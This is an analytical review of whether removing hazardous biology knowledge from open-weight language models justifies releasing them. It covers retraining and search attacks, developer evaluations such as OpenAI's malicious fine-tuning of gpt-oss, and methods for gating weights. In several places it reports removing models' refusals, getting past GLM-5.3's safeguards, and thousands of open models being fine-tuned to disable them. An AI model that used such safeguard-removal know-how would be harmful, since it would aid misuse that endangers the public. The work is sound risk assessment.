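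That conclusion goes too far. On new questions, which better measure what a model has learned, the faster filtered model still scored six points below the original unfiltered one. With only three runs and a spread of about five points between them, the gap could be due to chance, but the data doesn't show that there is no gap. A fair comparison would also let the attacker speed up the unfiltered model. Elsewhere, the paper more carefully describes its result as a limit on what developers can guarantee, which doesn't make removal useless.

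A developer could use the same idea to slow relearning. The February paper by Rosati and colleagues presents a defence that rewrites the weights so that further training makes the model break down. The defence worked on models with up to 20 billion parameters. But the paper also proves that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can restore normal training speed by enlarging the model, and that the resources needed grow only in proportion to the model's size.

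### Why the results differ

Retraining on about 300 million tokens did not restore EleutherAI's filtered models, while 100,000 tokens were enough to restore the largest document-filtered model in the DETER study. This is most likely because the studies measured different things. EleutherAI used exam questions about particular facts. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, mainly measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can get better at that by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical journals. It may predict the text as well as the unfiltered model long before it knows as much medicine.

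Model size probably matters too. An unfiltered model with a billion parameters contains little medical knowledge, so a filtered model of that size has less to recover. The protein study fits this explanation, since larger models lost more through filtering and needed more training to recover. However, the studies disagree about how much training recovery takes as a share of the original training. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share, while the protein study found that they needed a larger one.

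The breadth of the filtered subject may also affect how well removal holds. A model trained without medical text still learns much that is relevant from biology, chemistry and everyday writing, which could make retraining easier. Precise findings about particular pathogens appear in fewer places. EleutherAI found no consistent resistance to retraining in another group's models, whose developers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text. It suspects that filtering durably removes precise knowledge but not general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, filtering would be better suited to hazardous biology, but no study has varied only the breadth of the subject.

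Protein models also differ from language models in their training data. They learn from sequences, and the protein study found that they needed data from a particular viral family to do well on that family. A language model can pick up related facts from textbooks, news stories and papers on harmless organisms. It isn't clear whether this makes a language model easier to retrain or only makes its original training data harder to filter.

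Researchers could separate these explanations by removing one narrow and one broad subject from language models of several sizes, then retraining each model on papers about the missing subject. They would need to measure text prediction and test factual recall without showing the models a list of possible answers. They should also let the attacker choose the form of the weights that retrains fastest, since Rosati and colleagues showed how much that choice can change the result.

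## What did developers test before releasing open weights?

Developers of recent open-weight language models have mostly argued that a new model adds little risk beyond that of models people can already download, and seldom that it lacks hazardous knowledge. OpenAI filtered such knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss and tested the model with a web browser, but it too justified the release mainly by comparison with other models. Developers of some specialised biology models have instead relied on the absence of certain data from training.

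According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, developers test for misuse mainly by running automated tests, asking experts to try to get harmful help out of the model, or holding uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Developers often disclose little about how they ran these tests, so outsiders have trouble checking the results or comparing models.

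### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, developers of open-weight models typically reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will retrain. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

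The developers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, who could collect specialist training data but not build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker has far more money than one who spends under $100 on retraining. The developers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions while it used a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk.

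Refusal rates are a poor guide to a model's knowledge. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored above the approximate expert level of 20%.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss was one point better on a test of tacit knowledge and worse on the other three. The comparison mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level, at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system it had launched that July, as High.

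The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but often only by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On the long written questions, it did not clearly differ from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking.

The gpt-oss model had a clearer lead on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from protocols that experts had used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online. The experts described something going wrong and asked for the cause. Both the released and retrained versions of gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models but fell short of the human experts. Search should help least with this kind of question, so the lead probably comes more from what the model had learned or could work out than from search.

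OpenAI also worked with SecureBio on four tests, covering virology, molecular biology, work with human pathogens and rare expert knowledge. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The comparison didn't include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

The gap of 3 to 5 points probably overstates the difference between the underlying models. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain any of the competing models for biology. To estimate what browsing would add to DeepSeek R1, they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1. An attacker willing to spend millions on gpt-oss could spend the same money on DeepSeek R1.

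### What the browser added

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the retrained model's improvement in biology to the fact that it had stopped refusing and could browse. Anyone who has the weights can remove refusals and add browsing. The researchers don't give separate figures for the two, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from retrieval.

In computer security, the browser hardly helped. When the researchers let the model use one while solving hacking puzzles, it didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with missing facts. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches, so removing knowledge would presumably do less against hacking than against biological misuse.

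OpenAI restricted the browser during these tests to stop the model from looking up the answers. For the protocol questions, it blocked certain sources, including a popular website for sharing protocols. For the hacking puzzles, it blocked websites that published solutions. These retrieval filters make sense when testing ability, because a copied answer doesn't measure it. But an attacker wouldn't face these filters, so a test that hides working protocols may understate how much search would help them.

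### The halved biology data

OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects from the training data for gpt-oss. It also cut several biology datasets by about half, which affected biology broadly, not just hazardous material.

To see how cutting biology data had affected gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that does about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so the researchers expected it to be better at biology. They first trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same material as for gpt-oss. Gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with its general ability, with no visible effect from the missing data.

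A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a fact appears in n documents and a developer discards half of all documents at random. The chance that every copy disappears is

(1/2)ⁿ

A fact that appears in ten documents has about a 0.1% chance of disappearing, and on average five copies remain. A fact that appears in only one document has a 50% chance of disappearing, but the model would probably not have learned it well anyway. The training data therefore still contains nearly all the well-known facts, but in fewer copies. These facts may also appear elsewhere in the data, because OpenAI cut several biology datasets, not everything that mentions biology.

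A serious attempt at removal tries to find every document on the hazardous subject. EleutherAI did this and brought its models close to chance on hazardous biology. The filter that Chen and colleagues tested left about two thirds of the measurable knowledge in place, but even it selected documents because they were harmful. Keeping half of a biology dataset is a much weaker treatment, so its lack of a visible effect is little evidence of how well those filters work.

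The comparison is also a poor test of OpenAI's filters. Wallace and colleagues say only that o4-mini did not have the same cut in its biology data. If OpenAI had also filtered o4-mini's data for hazardous material, both models would have lost similar knowledge and the comparison would not reveal the loss. The two models may differ in other ways that affect their biology scores. GPQA, one of the general tests used to match them, also contains biology questions, so the matching may have hidden part of the difference the researchers were looking for.

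Later results suggest that gpt-oss kept a good deal of relevant knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, on 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens that could be used as weapons. Without tools, every model scored at least 48.3%, above the 31% that SecureBio considers enough to beat the median expert. The questions cover practical laboratory methods, and a filter for weapons-related text might reasonably leave some of these in, so the scores don't measure exactly what OpenAI tried to remove.

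Wallace and colleagues conclude from the o4-mini result that filtering had not been an easy way to improve safety, but also that attackers might gain little by giving gpt-oss more biology text. The second conclusion may hold for the ordinary biology that OpenAI had cut by half. It is less convincing for the hazardous documents, and the researchers say that training on these again, which they didn't try, might make the model more capable than their own retraining did.

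### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss would have been much the same without any filtering. Wallace and colleagues considered the added risk small because of the model's measured ability and because other open-weight models were already nearly as capable. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was already available.

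OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* says its results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They were not a formal finding that gpt-oss was safe, since OpenAI also weighs possible threats and available safeguards. Wallace and colleagues also describe their estimates as noisy and warn against looking only at added risk, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out.

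### Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how it decided to release them. The paper doesn't report filtering hazardous knowledge out of either model, and it describes removing dangerous capabilities through the choice of training data as an active research question.

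Thinking Machines thinks removing hazardous knowledge is promising for biology because a model learns precise findings from particular documents, which a developer can withhold. EleutherAI gives much the same reason. Thinking Machines recognises that a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge for itself, but doesn't discuss the simpler possibility that a search tool supplies it.

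The company's internal tests of Inkling covered dangerous knowledge and whether the models could apply it, other kinds of misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages using text, images and audio. Some of these tests involved tools, but the company doesn't mention web search.

Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in weapons-related science and computer security, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the models treated vulnerable users. Where they looked for dangerous capabilities, they found none that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow.

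Finally, Thinking Machines retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous capabilities. The retrained versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models. As Thinking Machines describes it, this test was milder than OpenAI's. It removed the refusals, but the company doesn't mention training the models further in biology or teaching them to browse. It also doesn't report scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was.

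Reflection AI's later figures provide some support for the claim that Inkling was comparable to other open-weight models. Inkling scored 55.5% on 107 text questions from a newer version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, second among the 13 open-weight models and less than a point behind GLM-5.2. Human experts scored 21.1%, so a model comparable to other open-weight models can still far outperform experts on a test of practical virology.

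Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights because it judged them unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use, and decided that neither would do so meaningfully. For more capable models, it proposes widening access in stages, starting with access through its own servers. During those stages it could still monitor use and withdraw access.

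### GLM-5.2 and its successor

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The model refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it in offensive computer security and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports this result, citing TechCrunch, and adds that Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the computer security tests on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in capability.

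The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits for software flaws but stated no such purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

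CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models partly reflects how people access them. CAISI tested the safeguards of the hosted American models with their companies' screening in place, but it ran GLM-5.2's weights itself, without such screening. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, since an attacker could also train away the remaining refusals.

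Neither set of refusal results shows whether Z.ai removed any hazardous knowledge. A model that has lost the knowledge may still answer every question, but incorrectly, and CAISI's biology test scored the model's compliance and level of detail, not its accuracy. Reflection AI's tests are more informative. GLM-5.2 scored highest on the virology questions, with 56.4%, so any removal left it with plenty of practical virology knowledge.

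According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not respond to TechCrunch's questions, although it is one of the two organisations behind the general framework by Tse and colleagues. GLM-5.2 was also the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks this shows how open models can help defenders. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because attackers can change their methods faster than institutions such as hospitals can respond.

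Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

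The delay gave defenders a little time but did not produce lasting safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that stands to benefit from the contrast they draw with its own hosted models.

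### Beam and Apertus 1.5

The newest of these releases is Beam, which Reflection AI published in November 2026. It is the company's first open-weight model and has about 501 billion parameters. The company says it filtered the training data for harmful content, but the steps it describes dealt with duplicates, personal information and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. It plans to add filters for particular harms in future models, which implies that it did not filter Beam's data for hazardous biology.

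Beam's scores are consistent with that. The table shows its results on four SecureBio tests, all taken without tools. The expert figures are rough reference points, because experts on some tests answered only questions in their own fields.

| Subject | Beam | Expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with human pathogens | 61.0% | 31% | 1st |
| Practical virology | 52.0% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
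| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Rare expert knowledge | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |

Beam did less well on two tasks in which models worked as agents over many steps, ranking eleventh on both. One tested whether an agent could plan orders of dangerous DNA that would get past suppliers' screening, and it was the only automated biology test in which the models had web search. Beam averaged 27.9% on this test, or 51.6% when the graders counted only the best of three attempts on each sequence.

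We can learn little about retrieval from this task, even though the models had a search tool. Most models mainly used the screening software and databases supplied with the task, and only some looked up methods online. Reflection AI attributes Beam's low average mainly to inconsistent choices about how to approach the problem. It did not report the models' scores without search, so we don't know how search affected them.

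Reflection AI also ran an uplift trial with 20 participants. It compared how much an early version of Beam and Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the company acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant. The comparison with Kimi K3 is suited to measuring how much help Beam adds beyond other models, but measuring Beam's total help would require a group with no model.

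The company rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning it saw no material increase in the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, more than most of those models. gpt-oss refused slightly fewer, and ten others refused 35.9% or less. But OpenAI and Thinking Machines had already shown that they could remove a model's refusals.

Other developers have asked public institutions to test a model before release. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of this Swiss model gave early access to Spiez Lab, part of Switzerland's civil protection office. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus tested the model's hacking ability, and the security team judged that none of the findings increased risk.

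### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two specialised biology models, did try to remove the relevant knowledge. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its DNA training data, and ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. Wei, Siegel and Henderson write in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that such filtering is meant to prevent misuse, especially because anyone can download and modify a model like Evo 2. One worry, according to Hanke, Maiwald and colleagues (2025), is that someone could use a model to generate genomes for viruses that infect humans. They call data filtering the default safeguard for such models.

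ESM3-open's developers found that the exclusion made the model substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. This is direct evidence about the effect of removal, which OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini couldn't provide.

It is easier to define what to remove for these models because databases label sequences by organism, so a developer can exclude a whole group of viruses. Facts about viruses, by contrast, appear throughout ordinary text. But the removal is not secure once the weights are public, since retraining the model on the missing sequences costs little. Scale AI, which worked on the same research as Wei and colleagues, also warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the filtered model and that common techniques can recover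 it.

### How the cases compare

| Model | Hazardous knowledge removed? | Search attached in biology tests? | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Partly, by filtering; some biology data also halved | Yes, with some websites blocked | Limited ability and little added risk over existing models |
| Inkling | No removal reported | Not reported | No material risk beyond existing open-weight models |
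| GLM-5.2 | No removal reported | No developer safety tests reported | No safety framework published |
| Beam | No filter for hazardous biology reported | In one automated test | No material increase in threat over comparable open-weight models |
| Evo 2 and ESM3-open | Yes, by excluding viral data | Not applicable | Exclusion intended to prevent misuse |

OpenAI came closest to testing removal against an attacker with a search tool. It built a worst-case version of gpt-oss that could browse, and it compared gpt-oss, whose biology data it had halved, with o4-mini, whose data it had not. But it didn't give o4-mini the same biology and browsing training, so the results can't show whether the missing data mattered once both models could search. The data reduction was also so mild that any difference would have been hard to detect.

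Developers who justify a release by comparison with existing models also have little need to test whether search can restore the removed knowledge. Suppose Thinking Machines had removed virology from Inkling and an attacker could recover all of it through search. Inkling would still be no more dangerous than the models it was compared with, so the argument for release would hold. The result of the comparison depends much more on which models are already available than on whether the removal worked. In 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1. A little over a year later, Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, a newer and more capable model.

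## Does knowledge removal justify releasing a model's weights?

Removing hazardous knowledge does not by itself justify releasing a model's weights. It makes an open release somewhat safer, but a search tool undermines the claim that a model without the knowledge is harmless. The remaining arguments for release are weaker, and they depend on how much removal slows an attacker, which open-weight models already exist, and whether people with a good reason to use the knowledge can get it another way.

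### The argument and its weak premise

The simple case for releasing such a model goes like this:

1. The model's weights don't contain the hazardous knowledge.
2. An attacker can't cheaply put the knowledge back.
3. A model that lacks the knowledge gives an attacker little help.
4. Releasing the weights therefore adds little risk.

The first two premises are about the weights, and developers can test them with closed-book exams and retraining. Both hold only in part, since removal usually leaves some knowledge behind and retraining has taken little compute in every model tested so far. A developer who solved both problems would still need the third premise. EleutherAI relies on it in a blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, arguing that a model with no working refusals is still "unlikely to be helpful if it is entirely ignorant of dangerous knowledge".

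A fact can be missing from a model's weights alone, or from both its weights and its context. The third premise is plausible when the context contains nothing useful, but an attacker can use a search tool to put the missing facts there. EleutherAI's open-book experiment showed how much difference that makes, and EleutherAI concludes in the same blog post that developers should combine filtering with other safeguards.

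A commentary on terrorist misuse from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point treats a model's capability as the upper limit of the threat, and its willingness to cooperate as what matters within that limit. Refusal training affects only willingness, whereas removing hazardous knowledge was meant to lower the limit. With a search tool attached, though, the limit also depends on the documents the model can retrieve, which the developer doesn't control.

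### Removal as one layer of defence

The most modest way to repair the argument for release is to claim only that removal makes misuse harder, rather than that the model is harmless. An attacker has to find, judge and combine documents, or gather enough text to retrain the model. EleutherAI defends its filter this way. It doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited retraining on good data, but hopes it will be enough against attackers who have little data. Casper and colleagues expect no more of any other safeguard in open weights, because enough fine-tuning can undo all of them. The practical aim is therefore to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble.

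An open release, however, removes most of the other layers, so protection depends almost entirely on knowledge removal. As an invented example, suppose a host uses a query filter, a document filter and a model without the hazardous knowledge, and each independently stops 90% of attempts. One attempt in a thousand then succeeds. If an attacker runs the same model at home without the two filters, one attempt in ten succeeds, even though knowledge removal stops the same share of attempts as before.

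A few safeguards lie outside the model, where an attacker can't switch them off. Companies can still screen orders for synthetic DNA, and whoever holds sensitive data can still restrict it. Nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public, and the international group of researchers, companies and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on safety research priorities gave this as a reason to invest in society's resilience to misuse. Removing knowledge from the model might also make these safeguards work better, because an attacker who needs more searches, time and advice from other people has more chances to attract attention, though nobody has measured how much this helps.

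The extra skill may be needed only once. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Most users of those models did not modify them themselves. Someone could similarly share a model with its knowledge restored, or a filtered model bundled with a search tool and a collection of papers. A defender of removal can reply, probably correctly, that far fewer people want to make biological weapons and that sharing such a bundle would be legally dangerous. But the protection then comes from people's reluctance to share as much as from the removal.

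The layering argument is a good reason for developers to remove hazardous knowledge before an open release. It isn't enough to justify the release itself, because a safeguard can halve a risk and still leave it too high.

### When comparable models already exist

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents marginal risk as one basis for deciding whether to release a model openly, but warns that it is hard to estimate how a system will change risk once people use it.

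In the simplest version, an attacker uses whichever available model helps most. Let b be their chance of completing some harmful task with the best existing open-weight model, and n their chance with the new one, with the same search tool in both cases. The release then adds

max(0, n − b)

Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of success using what is already available (b). A new model that gives the attacker a 35% chance adds no risk, whether or not its developer removed any knowledge. Removal matters when the new model would otherwise be stronger than everything already available. If the attacker's chance with the new model (n) would be 60% with the knowledge and is 45% without it, removal cuts the added risk from 20 percentage points to 5. If removal lowers n to 40%, the release adds no risk by this measure.

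This version of the argument requires less of removal than the original did. The new model can still be useful to an attacker, as long as it is no more useful than models they could already download. Those models are already quite capable. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the leading ones. It also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in computer security.

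But an attacker can use more than one model. An older open-weight model that still has the hazardous knowledge could answer questions for a newer one that lacks it, much as a search tool would. If the newer model reasons better, the pair might be more useful than either alone. A developer who compares models one at a time would miss this.

A series of small increases can also add up to a large one. If each new release raises the total risk by 5%, each developer may consider its own increase negligible, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times its original level (1.05²⁰). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of compounding.

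Comparison with existing models also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. Still, once a model like R1 is available, every later developer can cite it to justify releasing their own.

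Defenders of the marginal standard can reply that withholding a model protects nobody if people can download an equally dangerous one. This is a good reply for a single release, but over many releases developers also need a limit that doesn't change as models improve.

In a policy published on 3 December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek tries to combine the two. The policy sorts models into three tiers in each of four risk areas, including chemical and biological weapons, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

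| Tier | Capability in the area of risk | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below frontier models | Further analysis against fixed red lines, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above frontier models | The same committee's approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines |

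An L1 release can't raise the level of the strongest open-weight model, so many such releases don't cause the gradual increase described above. Models in the higher tiers can, and for them the company has to consult limits that don't depend on what others have released. DeepSeek also assesses open weights separately from its hosted service and tests them without the service's guardrails, as 刘 explains, because those guardrails aren't released with the weights.

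The policy's status is uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), which relied on copies saved by social media users, reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. Even if DeepSeek restores it, an internal committee would decide whether a model had crossed the company's own red lines.

Tse and colleagues also support comparison with existing tools, but note that most current evaluations don't do this systematically. They would scale safeguards to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards.

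### A public version and a full version

Another argument for release is that a developer could still serve people who need the removed knowledge. A vaccine researcher, for example, may want a model that knows a lot about dangerous viruses. A developer could publish a version without that knowledge and give vetted users access to a full version on its own servers.

A developer who wants one version with the hazardous knowledge and a public version without it could train two models, but that roughly doubles the cost. Adding the missing knowledge to the public model afterwards is cheaper, but *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that a model may learn a subject less well when the material is added later than when it is included from the start. The paper's method is meant to produce both versions from one training run by storing the hazardous knowledge in a part of the weights that the developer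 can later delete.

After each batch of text, a training program normally corrects all the weights so that the model would have predicted the text better. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small group of weights for the hazardous subject and controls which corrections go where:

- For text labelled as hazardous, the program corrects only the reserved weights.
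- For text labelled as harmless, it sets the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- For unlabelled text, it trains the whole model normally.

When training ends, the developer keeps one copy as it is and sets the reserved weights to zero in the other.

The method also works fairly well on hazardous documents that nobody has labelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, training updates from similar unlabelled text tend to go to those weights too. In a test that treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, a small model was trained on 144 million tokens (words or parts of words) of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved weights were deleted, it retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than one million tokens. Data filtering offers no comparable protection, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter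 misses. In a separate test on Wikipedia, the method made training about 6% less efficient for general knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each restricted subject. If h_in is the signal entering the layer, its output is

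h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

Here E₁ is the large core that every version uses, and the other Eᵢ are the modules for particular subjects. Each mᵢ is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). A version for virologists would have the virology module on and the other subject modules off.

Roland and colleagues tested this with virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. They compared five versions, one for the core and one for each subject. An 800-million-parameter model with its modules switched off performed much like separate models trained on filtered data, and training it took a fifth of the computation. When the researchers labelled only half the training text, the modular model removed knowledge more effectively than filtering did. It predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model given 60% of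 the normal training, while the filtered model matched one given 85%. Both figures are high partly because much of predicting a scientific paper is predicting ordinary English.

The method's results stayed close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They don't know whether the method would work at the scale of leading models, or whether its effects would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also concede that no method can cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily.

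For an open release, the developer would have to delete the module from the published file, because Roland and colleagues could restore a removed capability to its original level just by turning its switch back up. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights could do the same.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, try a bolder approach in which everyone downloads the same complete weights. The model behaves like an ordinary public one until an authorised user rearranges about 5% of the weights, swapping components between layers as a secret key specifies. This gives the model the restricted abilities. A 180-million-parameter model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. They report that the method also resisted attempts to extract the restricted abilities by fine-tuning or with part of the key.

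The key suits a hospital or laboratory that is authorised to use the full model but can't send its data to an outside server. For truly hazardous knowledge it seems a poor choice, because every downloaded copy still contains that knowledge. The key is small and easy to pass on. If one authorised user leaks it, the developer can't stop it from working on copies that people already have. The researchers have also tested only models of 180 and 650 million parameters, on languages, instructions and invented facts.

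None of these methods stops the public version of a model from using information in its prompt, and *Beyond Data Filtering* acknowledges this about its own method. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, so their results don't show what a model with a deleted module could do if given a virology paper.

Search creates a deeper problem for the two-version argument. If the public version with a search tool does nearly as well as the full version, the removal offers little protection and vetted researchers gain little from the full version. If the public version does much worse, both the removal and vetted access are worth having. By comparing the two versions, both with search, the developer could measure how much the removal protects and how much legitimate users lose without the full version.

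The controls on the full version work only while it stays on a server. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) proposes a similar system in which a host unlocks extra parts of a model for authorised requests. It assumes attackers can't alter the weights or the host's computer, and it leaves search tools to a separate authorisation system. A vetted scientist might therefore need permission for each source, while an anonymous person with the public weights could search anything.

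EleutherAI suggests a simpler arrangement for hosted models. The host runs one filtered model and connects it to a database of sensitive documents only for trusted users. This relies on the model's ability to use documents it has never seen, the same ability that makes filtering unreliable in an open release.

### Releases are permanent while search improves

Because nobody can recall published weights, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* concludes that everything a developer does before an open release matters more.

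Knowledge removal is especially vulnerable to this problem because it protects less as search tools improve. Better tools will also help attackers who use older models with their knowledge intact, but they help more when a model is missing more facts. A filtered model that was no more dangerous than its rivals at release could therefore become more dangerous than them later, particularly if it reasons better.

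Tse and colleagues argue that stronger reasoning made DeepSeek-R1 more practical to misuse, that people could already get around its safeguards, and that later fine-tuning could weaken them further. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. A much better search tool would be a sensible trigger. The results can inform a warning or the developer's next release, but the developer can't recall weights it has already released.

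Developers can partly allow for future improvements in tools by testing under conditions more favourable to the attacker than today's. The simplest way is to give the model the right documents directly, as EleutherAI did, but with a long and realistic task. If the model still fails with every necessary document in its context, better search alone is unlikely to make it succeed. This test wouldn't cover improvements in the software that plans an agent's work, or pairing the model with a stronger one.

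Developers can also delay publishing the weights, since publication is irreversible. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises them to begin with hosted or otherwise restricted access and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged after a sufficient time. This would reveal many unexpected uses. It would reveal less about careful attackers, who have every reason to wait for the weights, and little about the risk from search tools that don't exist yet.

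### The benefits of openness

Waiting to release weights also has drawbacks, because open weights are useful in ways that hosted models often aren't. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Much of what researchers know about knowledge removal also comes from experiments on open weights. For example, outsiders could retrain EleutherAI's filtered models, and rewrite the weights to make the models learn faster, because EleutherAI had published the weights.

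Privacy is another strong argument for open weights, especially for organisations such as hospitals. As 观察者网 reports, DeepSeek defended open weights in its policy partly on these grounds, and argued that users who can customise their own defences depend less on a single provider.

US businesses depend on three providers for roughly 88% of their AI use through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection AI, which publishes open-weight models and benefits from the argument, but providers with that much of the market can still raise prices, withdraw models or decide which research to allow. Some companies that sell closed models also see the value of open ones. In July 2026 Anthropic joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's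 *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

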